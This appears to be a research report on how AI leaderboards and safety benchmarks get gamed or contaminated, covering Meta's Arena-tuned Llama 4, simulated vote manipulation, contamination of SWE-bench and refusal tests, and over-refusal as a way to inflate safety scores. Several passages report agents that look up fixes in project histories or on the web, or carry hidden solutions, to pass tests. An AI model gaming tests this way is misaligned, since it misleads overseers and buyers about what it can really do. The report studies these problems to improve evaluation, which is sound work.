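The clearest case of a developer preparing a model for Arena came in early April 2025, when Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417, above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released. Meta had described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

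That version ranked second. The Decoder reports that it dropped to fifth when LMArena switched on "style control", which adjusts the ratings for the length and formatting of answers. This suggests that some of its appeal came from presentation. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. AINews reports that it finished behind several older models, including GPT-4o. Yet Meta had claimed at launch that Maverick could beat GPT-4o on many benchmarks, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

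LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge the answers themselves. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. It also promised to update its rules.

In its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta partly disclosed the difference by crediting the score to "an experimental chat version". Meta told reporters that it often experiments with different versions and that this one "also performs well on LM Arena". It denied training on benchmarks. LM Arena's rules at the time didn't forbid custom versions.

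So it is not clear that Meta broke a rule. But a company doesn't usually build a chat version, enter it on a leaderboard, advertise the result and then release a different one unless it values the ranking. Someone who chose Maverick for its second place would have received a model that ranked 30 places lower, because the second-place version was not the served model, which is the version and configuration that customers receive.

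Maverick did less well on other tests from the start. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. A buyer who checked a second source would have had reason to doubt the Arena score.

### Do developers catch up where they are weak?

Maverick is one model, but Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for signs of competition across the whole field in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They used Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Arena publishes separate ratings for different kinds of prompt, and the researchers used the eight with the longest record, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

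For each new release, they compared how much a developer improved in a category with how far it had been behind the best rival:

improvement = *β* × gap to the best rival + fixed effects

The fixed effects account for each developer's usual rate of progress in a category and for how much everyone improved in that category in the same quarter. The estimate of *β* was 0.48, so a developer 30 points behind in coding and 10 points behind in creative writing would be expected to gain about 10 points more in coding than in creative writing. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to analyse.

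Chance could produce a similar pattern. If a model gets a low coding rating through bad luck, its developer will seem to lag and then catch up when the next model has ordinary luck. Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to the same companies releasing more models.

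But different developers' models still had different strengths. The researchers measured each developer's relative strengths after allowing for its overall level and for how high ratings tend to be in each category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either better than expected in every quarter or worse than expected in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. Differences between developers' strengths grew at first and later narrowed.

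Their theory suggests why such differences might last. It assumes that developers care about how often they beat their rivals, not about their exact rank. A little more spending then brings a little more reward, so the competition can stabilize if spending also has diminishing returns. In Chen and colleagues' game, by contrast, overtaking a rival brings a sudden jump in reward, so developers keep trying to outdo each other.

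In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete on two equally important skills, which we can call coding and writing. The first is four times as good as the second at turning money into coding ability, and the second has the same advantage in writing. Each has spent one unit on its stronger skill and nothing on the other. Further spending on the stronger skill would then raise a developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals what it costs. Spending on the weaker skill would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer invests in it. If they were equally good at improving both skills, they could end up with identical models.

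The study also found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the tokens that the researchers could match on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. This is limited evidence that customers follow Arena. The leader would be expected to beat a model 150 points behind it about 70% of the time, so the band includes models that are noticeably worse. Customers who had never heard of Arena would also tend to choose good models, and OpenRouter automatically picks the model for some requests.

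Usage became more spread out across developers as the ratings converged. The effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure would be four if four developers had equal shares of usage, and lower if one of them dominated.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and ordinary progress could explain most of it. A company whose model is bad at coding has a good reason to fix that even without a ranking, because programmers are large customers. Methods also spread between companies, and copying an improvement is usually easier than making the next one. The gaps could also be narrowing partly because of how people vote. If most voters ask questions that any good model can answer, they will have trouble telling the best models apart.

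A convincing test would compare ranked developers or skills with ones that no leaderboard ranked. If developers caught up just as quickly in unranked skills, the ranking probably made little difference.

### More ways to gain places

A developer can also rise on a leaderboard without changing its model. Hays and colleagues studied what happens when a developer openly submits several copies of the same model. If 10 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, 14 models compete and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

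One simulation treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and generated new votes from them. Some models moved up at least seven places when their developer added a single copy. Copies helped most in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer.

The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then get a higher rating than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer ranks copy 1 of a model above copy 2, and the votes give them 1,300 and 1,320 points. The leaderboard would cut copy 2's rating to 1,300, so the developer would gain nothing from copy 2's luck.

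But a developer may have a reason to lie about the order. If its open-weight model could lead the open-weight category, the developer might list it above a better proprietary model so that an unlucky score for the proprietary model can't lower the open-weight model's standing. The researchers suggest applying the rule separately within each category to prevent this.

People who want to raise a model's ranking can also manipulate the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

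The first method is to identify the unnamed models and vote for whichever answer helps the favoured model. Voting dishonestly in contests between two of its rivals can also help, because it changes their ratings. This method moved models up by as many as 20 places with up to 10,000 added votes, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. The researchers could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80% precision.

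The second is to ask questions that suit the model. If a model is unusually good at Amharic, its supporters can write all their prompts in Amharic and vote honestly.

The third is to add copies of some other model that the favoured model beats easily but its main rival doesn't. Suppose A wins 45% of its contests with B, so B ranks first. Now someone adds model C, which loses to A 80% of the time but to B only 40% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the average win rates are:

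A: (45 + 80) / 2 = 62.5%

B: (55 + 40) / 2 = 47.5%

Model A now ranks first, although voters still prefer Model B when they see the two side by side. In the Arena data, adding 10 copies of a well-chosen model lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

Together, the three methods could raise a model by up to 45 places. Both teams' results come from simulations, and neither team shows that a developer has used such methods. The live site also has far more votes than the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, so moving a well-established model there would take many more false votes.

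### Cheating on agent benchmarks

People who build agents have already cheated on a public benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Its *leaderboard integrity update* names three entrants whose results the organisers removed or corrected.

OpenBlock hid encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, and later apologised publicly. It also changed the time limits on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and said it didn't know this was cheating. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the files Terminal-Bench uses to check answers. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident, and the organisers invited it to enter again. On several attempts, ForgeCode's agent downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its own instructions. The organisers changed those scores to zero.

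These entrants build the software around a model and don't necessarily train the model. The incidents show that some people will cheat for a place on a technical leaderboard, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI trains models to do so.

Builders who alter the test lose their place on the leaderboard, while an agent that finds and exploits a loophole by itself gets zero for that attempt. Entrants must now submit a full record of each successful attempt, and an AI judge checks these records for signs that the agent exploited a loophole.

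An agent can find such loopholes even when its developer doesn't want it to. At the AI company Poolside, the score of a training run for the Laguna M.1 model rose by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software. The score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) lists the shortcuts that agents used: reading the project's stored history, finding the project's own fix on GitHub, and searching the web for solutions.

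US government testers had the same problem. On a related test, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave agents internet access so that they could install software they needed. NIST reports that OpenAI's o3 used that access to look up newer versions of the code, which already contained the fix.

Poolside noticed the problem because the improvement was suspiciously large. A 3% gain might have passed as progress, and a company under pressure to climb a ranking would have less reason to look closely. Detailed records let outsiders check. According to NIST, after someone found that agents on SWE-bench could read the answers in a project's history, people reviewed the published records to see which leaderboard results were affected.

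### What would carry over to safety rankings

Evidence that someone deliberately targeted a ranking is much rarer than evidence that it would be possible.

| Evidence | Does it show deliberate targeting? | Relevance to safety rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's unreleased Maverick | Strong, though Meta may not have broken a rule | High, if a publisher tests a version that customers don't get |
| Solutions hidden in OpenBlock's agent | Strong, but OpenBlock entered as an agent builder | High for agent tests with public answers |
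| Meta's 27 private versions | Moderate, as Meta may just have been choosing what to release | High, if developers can hide bad results |
| Better scores after training on Arena data | None, as the researchers did the training themselves | Moderate, since many safety tests also have public prompts |
| Catching up in weak categories | Weak, as ordinary progress would look similar | Unknown |
| Extra copies and dishonest votes | None, only simulations | Low for tests that don't use public votes |

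The safety leaderboards described so far mostly rely on fixed tests, software judges or experts, so nobody can raise a model's rank by voting for it. Developers also have less reason to try to raise a model's safety rank, because nobody has shown that a better one increases sales, whereas Meta put its Arena score in a launch announcement.

A developer could improve its score on almost any noisy test, including a safety test, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The confidence interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% cheating rate on Gray Swan's test corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If all of that uncertainty were luck that changed from one test to the next, a developer that did this with 10 identical copies could expect to publish a rate of about 1.5%. The real gain would be smaller because some of the uncertainty comes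 from the choice of scenarios, which would be the same for every copy. There is no sign that Gray Swan lets developers do this, but a buyer can reasonably ask any publisher how many versions a developer tested and whether the developer could withhold results.

Catching up could improve safety. If Google responded to its weak results on Gray Swan's cheating test by training agents that cheat less, its customers would benefit even if it did so only to improve its ranking. A researcher could eventually repeat Raman and colleagues' analysis on Gray Swan's tracker, comparing releases before and after December 2026, when the results became public. If developers start to close their gaps faster on the hazards that Gray Swan ranks, but not on others, the leaderboard would be a likely reason. Researchers would still need other tests to find out whether the agents had become safer or only better at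 Gray Swan's scenarios.

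## How does test material get into training, and do hidden tests prevent it?

Most test material probably gets into training without anyone cheating. Developers train models on text from across the internet, where public benchmarks are posted. If a publisher keeps its questions secret, models can't easily memorise them, but developers can still train for that kind of question, and the questions become less secret as the publisher uses the test. Most measurements of these problems come from mathematics and coding. There is much less evidence about safety tests, and the clearest figures are for safety filters, not chatbots.

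### Copies, near copies and practice

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In the simplest case, researchers post their benchmark online, a web crawler collects the page, and a developer trains on it without noticing. A developer could also add the questions on purpose, and the trained model would look much the same.

Test material can remain in training data even after developers delete exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists several forms it can take, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic data. A forum post that explains a test question in different words is almost as useful as the question itself. If a developer trains on examples written by another model that had seen the benchmark, the developer may not know that the examples draw on it.

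A developer can tune a model to a specific test without training on the test's own questions. If the developer knows that a benchmark consists of short word problems, it can write thousands of new ones and train on those. A search for leaked questions won't detect this.

Agents can also look up answers during the test, as some did on GitHub. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls this search-time contamination. It can spoil a test even if no model has trained on the questions, but publishers can largely prevent it by turning off internet access.

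### Ways to detect contamination

Developers commonly search their training data for runs of words that also appear in a benchmark, and remove the matches. This works for exact copies but misses paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the training data.

They can instead test what a model remembers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split the description of each coding task into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from general to specific. If the model mentioned a specific detail it hadn't been shown yet, it had probably seen the task before.

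It is hard to tell whether a model has memorised test material or is guessing well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly identified file paths up to 76% of the time for a coding benchmark, but also up to 53% of the time for files from elsewhere. The second figure makes the first much weaker evidence of memorisation. A model may also have learned something useful from a question without being able to recite it, so failure to recite a question doesn't show that it was absent from training.

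Another method checks how much probability a model assigns to the exact wording of a test question, but many developers don't reveal those probabilities to customers. *Cross-Context Verification* suggests asking for the same solution in several separate sessions, because a model that has memorized an answer should keep repeating it. But a model that is actually solving the problem might also repeat its answer if there is only one sensible solution.

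*SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a set of coding tests, compares models' solutions with the official ones. It didn't find the many near-identical solutions that would be expected if models were reciting from memory. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models had never seen the tasks.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty, then checking whether a model's score falls. The size of the drop shows roughly how much the public score overstates the model's ability, which is what a buyer needs to know. The main challenge is making the new questions as difficult as the originals.

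### A rewritten school mathematics test

The best-known example is a rewrite of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

Three checks suggested that the new problems were similar to the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

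Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence of Goodhart's law. That finding is the most relevant to rankings, but it doesn't show whether the developers trained on the test deliberately.

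Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems. This relationship explained about 36% of the variation in the drops, so memorisation was probably only part of the cause. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed the test from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop in score, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

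A rewrite like this can't detect test-specific tuning. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar word problems, its score will rise on both the old and new sets.

### What became of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can affect more recent models. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to fix a bug in an open-source Python project and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers regularly quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

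OpenAI became suspicious of its own results because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added to the software in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

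OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced one fix almost exactly, but only after a hint that nearly described the solution, so that example is less convincing. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so its results don't show which developer had the biggest problem.

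Many of the tasks were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. If models could pass the faulty tasks only by having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. Near the top of such a leaderboard, a model that has memorized the official fixes has a large advantage over one that writes good code but hasn't seen them.

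*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination affected the scores of the top ten entries. With the suspect tasks removed, scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 80% into about 71%. On tasks rated as taking one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the largest overall drop was 55.9%. These figures may overstate the effect, because a model could have solved some of the removed tasks without remembering them.

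OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it and no model that had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

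Some developers now try to correct their own scores. *SWE Atlas* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and left the suspect problems out of its headline results. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it lets the developer choose which questions count. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner set of questions. The leaderboard's publisher could then apply the same exclusions to every model.

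### When the test is a list of harmful requests

Refusal tests are especially easy to train on because almost every question has the same right answer. A developer can pair each of HarmBench's 400 public requests with a refusal and train a model on the pairs.

Training on test prompts can be legitimate safety work. Memorising the answer to one arithmetic problem teaches a pupil almost nothing, but a model that learns to refuse a particular request for malware will refuse it when a user makes it. Some of what it learns may also carry over to similar requests. A developer that ignored a public list of dangerous requests to keep its test scores uncontaminated would be putting its customers second.

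Training on a test's prompts spoils the test even if it makes the model safer, because the publisher uses those few hundred prompts to estimate how the model responds to millions of others. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, both in the test and outside it. After training on the test prompts, it refuses 99% of them and 84% of new ones. Its refusal rate on new requests has risen by 4 percentage points, but its test score has risen by 19.

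Memorisation is also harder to detect in safety tests than in coding tests. If a model reproduces an obscure comment from a software project, that comment was clearly in its training data. But a refusal such as "I can't help with that" could result from either memorising the prompt or identifying the danger. Researchers can ask a model to complete the text of a test prompt, but success would show only that the prompt was in the training data, not that the refusal was.

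*SORRY-Bench* (2024), which introduced a public test of refusals, warned that its prompts might end up in training data and suggested adding a private set. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, reports that none of its training sets contained the exact prompts from its attack tests, although one set used for a comparison method covered the same topics. *Gate AI* (2026) asserts that well-known prompt-injection datasets are "almost certainly" in the training data of every modern detector, but doesn't measure this.

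The clearest comparison of public and new safety prompts is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones, where four other filters did better.

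The raw figures exaggerate the problem for some classifiers. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that let nearly everything through would automatically do better on the public set. Young also gives each classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts overall, which makes it possible to estimate how many it caught in each set:

| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
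|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are calculations from Young's results. They give ranges because the results don't show how each filter handled the 10 harmless new prompts. In these calculations, LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop almost disappears, but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still did much worse on the new prompts.

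Even that doesn't prove contamination, as Young acknowledges, because the new prompts were subtler. One public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency, while in a new one, someone claiming to be a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A filter could easily miss the second even if it had never trained on the first. Zhang and colleagues had shown that their new mathematics problems were about as hard as the old ones, but Young had no similar check for the prompts.

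### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

A hidden test set is a set of questions that the publisher keeps from developers. MLCommons uses both a hidden set and a public one in AILuminate. According to its description of the method, it commissioned more than twice as many prompts as it needed from several suppliers and then split them. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test.

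The practice and hidden sets don't overlap, and MLCommons has balanced them so that a system should score about the same on both. A developer can use the practice set to find weaknesses before taking the official test. If its system did much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, that would suggest the system had learned the practice prompts too closely. Publishing both scores would give buyers a check similar to GSM1k, but for safety. However, developers currently can't publish practice results under the MLCommons name.

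MLCommons offers the practice set for "iterative in-house alignment", which seems to permit adjusting a system until it passes. But it also asks developers not to train on the prompts, because the practice score would then no longer predict the official one. A developer could use the set for alignment without training on its prompts by looking for types of failure in the practice results and writing its own training examples to fix them.

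The hidden official set can't rule out test-specific tuning, because it comes from the same suppliers as the practice set and covers the same twelve hazards. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 2% of harmful prompts of every kind. After its developer trains it on the practice set, the rate falls to 0.2% on the practice prompts, 0.8% on the official prompts and 1.6% on harmful requests from real users. The difference between 0.2% and 0.8% would show that the chatbot had learned the practice prompts. But a buyer who sees only the official result would think the violation rate had more than halved, when it had fallen by only a fifth for real users.

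MLCommons also keeps its judging models private, but the online practice test uses the same models, and developers can see how it classifies individual prompts. With enough practice runs, a developer could learn which kinds of answer these models accept without seeing a hidden question.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check the questions in a hidden test. Researchers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because anyone could read its tasks, and Jiang found the scoring error in VLA-Arena by running the public code. Similar faults in a hidden test could go unnoticed for years. Buyers would have to trust the publisher to find them, and a publisher that sells services to the companies it ranks might not be impartial.

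A hidden question also stops being entirely secret once the publisher uses it, because testing a proprietary model normally requires sending the full text of every question to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams, because pupils forget most of the questions but a server can store them all. A developer that doesn't intend to cheat might still collect the prompts in its logs and later train on them.

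Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with GSM1k. They believed developers didn't usually train on such data, but still kept some finished problems out of the test in case the rest leaked. A publisher can ask developers not to store its prompts, but it can't easily check that they comply. Running the model on the publisher's own machines is safer, but developers of proprietary models seldom allow that.

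Each score also reveals some information about the test. If MLCommons reported a pass or fail for each of the 12,000 official prompts, a developer would receive 12,000 yes-or-no answers. MLCommons instead reports only an overall grade and one for each of the twelve hazards. A grade with five possible values contains at most as much information as log₂5, or about 2.3, yes-or-no answers, so 13 grades contain at most as much as about 30. A developer could still learn more by submitting many slightly different versions and comparing their grades, which is a reason to limit how often each developer can take the test.

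A drawback of hiding the official prompts is that an honest developer can't find out which ones its system failed. It might learn that its chatbot is weak on privacy, for example, but it would have to use the practice set to work out why.

### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content, mainly the questions and answers, private. They would publish its design, which is an account of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does so.

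Truong and colleagues' main model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but explains what they cover and releases studies of how well scores predict university marks. Truong and colleagues also discuss the US government's face recognition tests, which use secret images but published procedures. By contrast, Stanford's HELM publishes both its questions and its design, while the data company Scale AI reveals little about either for its SEAL leaderboards.

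AILuminate already comes close to this proposal, since it has a public standard and hidden questions. But a safety benchmark modeled on the SAT would also need evidence that its scores predict something useful, perhaps that systems with better grades give customers fewer harmful answers.

Truong and colleagues' proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be public. They include the rules for judging and combining answers in the content they want to keep private, but later say that scoring criteria should be public. Publishing the rules would be much better for buyers, and publishers can do it without revealing any prompts. Buyers who don't know how much weight a publisher gives to refusals can't tell whether the ranking suits them, and a secret formula could hide errors as easily as secret questions could.

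Publishers could also release old questions on a fixed date. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three sufficiently different open models reached 95% accuracy on it. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the questions, though only after people had relied on the scores. The publisher would need a new set of questions after each release.

### Who pays for new questions

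Many safety benchmarks may never get a second set of questions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities or companies for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). The researchers wanted to discuss how ideas of safety change over time and had deliberately left out data leakage, but the participants raised it themselves.

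Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. That person thought a prompt was useful only until its author shared it, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four hadn't changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

They generally blamed weak incentives or the time and resources that updates would take. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost motivation because they couldn't tell whether anyone used it. Another, who worked on mental health, had trouble getting new data. The participants who worked in industry relied on attack testing, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks.

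Five people, mostly from the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the whole field. But the burdens they describe are a particular problem for hidden tests, which need new questions regularly to stay hidden. MLCommons expects to add or replace AILuminate prompts over time. Its last split required more than 24,000 prompts per language, and the mental health participant's experience suggests that expert questions can be much harder to produce. That participant's benchmark needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling before the psychiatric experts agreed well enough on which answers were harmful.

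## What can raise a safety score without making a model safer?

Even without leaked test questions or publisher errors, a developer can raise its model's safety score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, training it to spot well-known attacks or putting a filter around it. A score can also rise because a new model is generally more capable, or because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Some of these changes do protect certain customers. There is little evidence that developers use them to game safety rankings, but researchers have measured several of the effects.

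### Refusing anything that looks risky

The easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, ten of them harmful. It refuses eight of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless questions. The developer then makes it more cautious, and it refuses nine of the ten and 8% of the harmless questions. On a test that contains only harmful requests, its refusal rate rises from 80% to 90%. But the chatbot now refuses about 800 harmless questions a day instead of 100, to stop one more harmful one. Some of the 800 will come from parents who want to know how much of a medicine is dangerous for a child.

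AILuminate's grade depends on the percentage of violating answers, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would presumably get an Excellent. A formula that penalises over-refusal, like the one Artificial Analysis uses, removes most of this advantage, but only if the harmless questions are hard enough that an overcautious model would refuse them. Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest, a common over-refusal test, as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well.

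A badly chosen formula can reward excessive caution even when a test includes harmless cases. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this in R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of records that really are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

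F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = (2 × 0.527) / 1.527 = 0.690

That beats five of the 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of the safe records, but its F1, calculated from its other results, is about 0.70, so the two models look equally good. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's results on the two kinds of record, is 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama and 0.5 for the program.

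R-Judge tests how models judge other agents, so this doesn't show that any developer has made a chatbot refuse more in order to rank higher. Developers also have a legitimate reason to accept some over-refusal. Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's safety classifiers will still block some harmless uses. The model was better at hacking than its predecessors, so the company chose a wider safety margin while it worked to make the classifiers more accurate. Blocking a programmer by mistake wastes a few minutes, which is far less harmful than giving an attacker an answer that might help them break into a hospital's network. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

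### Blocking the attacks that everyone knows

Many jailbreaks have a recognisable style, such as asking the model to play a character without rules or writing the request in code. A developer can collect examples of each style and train the model to refuse them. The model may then learn to recognise the style without getting better at detecting harm in the request itself.

Suppose a leaderboard uses ten attack styles, each of which works 40% of the time. The developer trains against eight of them and cuts their success rate to 2%. The average attack success rate becomes:

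(8 × 2% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 9.6%

An attacker who knows either of the other two styles still succeeds 40% of the time, although the score makes the model look four times as hard to break.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that some of their public code repositories include successful jailbreak responses, with no warning or access control. They were concerned that attackers would use this material, but a developer could just as easily train on it.

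CalypsoAI observed that Crescendo, a published attack, was becoming less effective while two of CalypsoAI's own attacks kept working. This is still the best evidence of narrow hardening on a safety leaderboard, but it is weak because CalypsoAI's attacks may simply have been better. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index's attack test could also miss narrow hardening, since it covers only common techniques. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

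A developer could reply that most people who want to misuse a chatbot probably copy a trick they found online. That is a good defence of the training, but a buyer worried about skilled attackers would still be wrong to rely on the score.

### Putting the filter around only one version

A developer can also raise a score by adding a safety classifier and leaving the model unchanged. This makes the service safer for every customer who gets the same classifier, but the score misleads a buyer who uses the model without it.

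Anthropic openly sells one model with two levels of protection. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those areas, for approved people and organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the same is true of the 5.2 versions. If a leaderboard finds that Fable 5.2 refuses nearly all requests for help with hacking, a security firm with access to Mythos 5.2 can't assume the same about the version it uses.

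This is transparent, since the two versions have different names and the system card explains the difference. It would be worse if a developer gave a publisher a filtered version under the same name as an unfiltered one. The closest documented case is the custom version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena, though that leaderboard ranked capability rather than safety.

Filters also cover only some hazards. A classifier that screens for weapons recipes won't stop an agent from deleting another team's files. A company that buys an agent for its build servers could therefore pay for a safety advantage that doesn't reduce its own risk.

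### When a more capable model looks safer

A developer might also move up a safety leaderboard just by training a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title term for presenting general capability progress as safety progress, and tested how many safety benchmarks made this possible.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

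Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

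| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% |
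| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text adventures | −49.9% |
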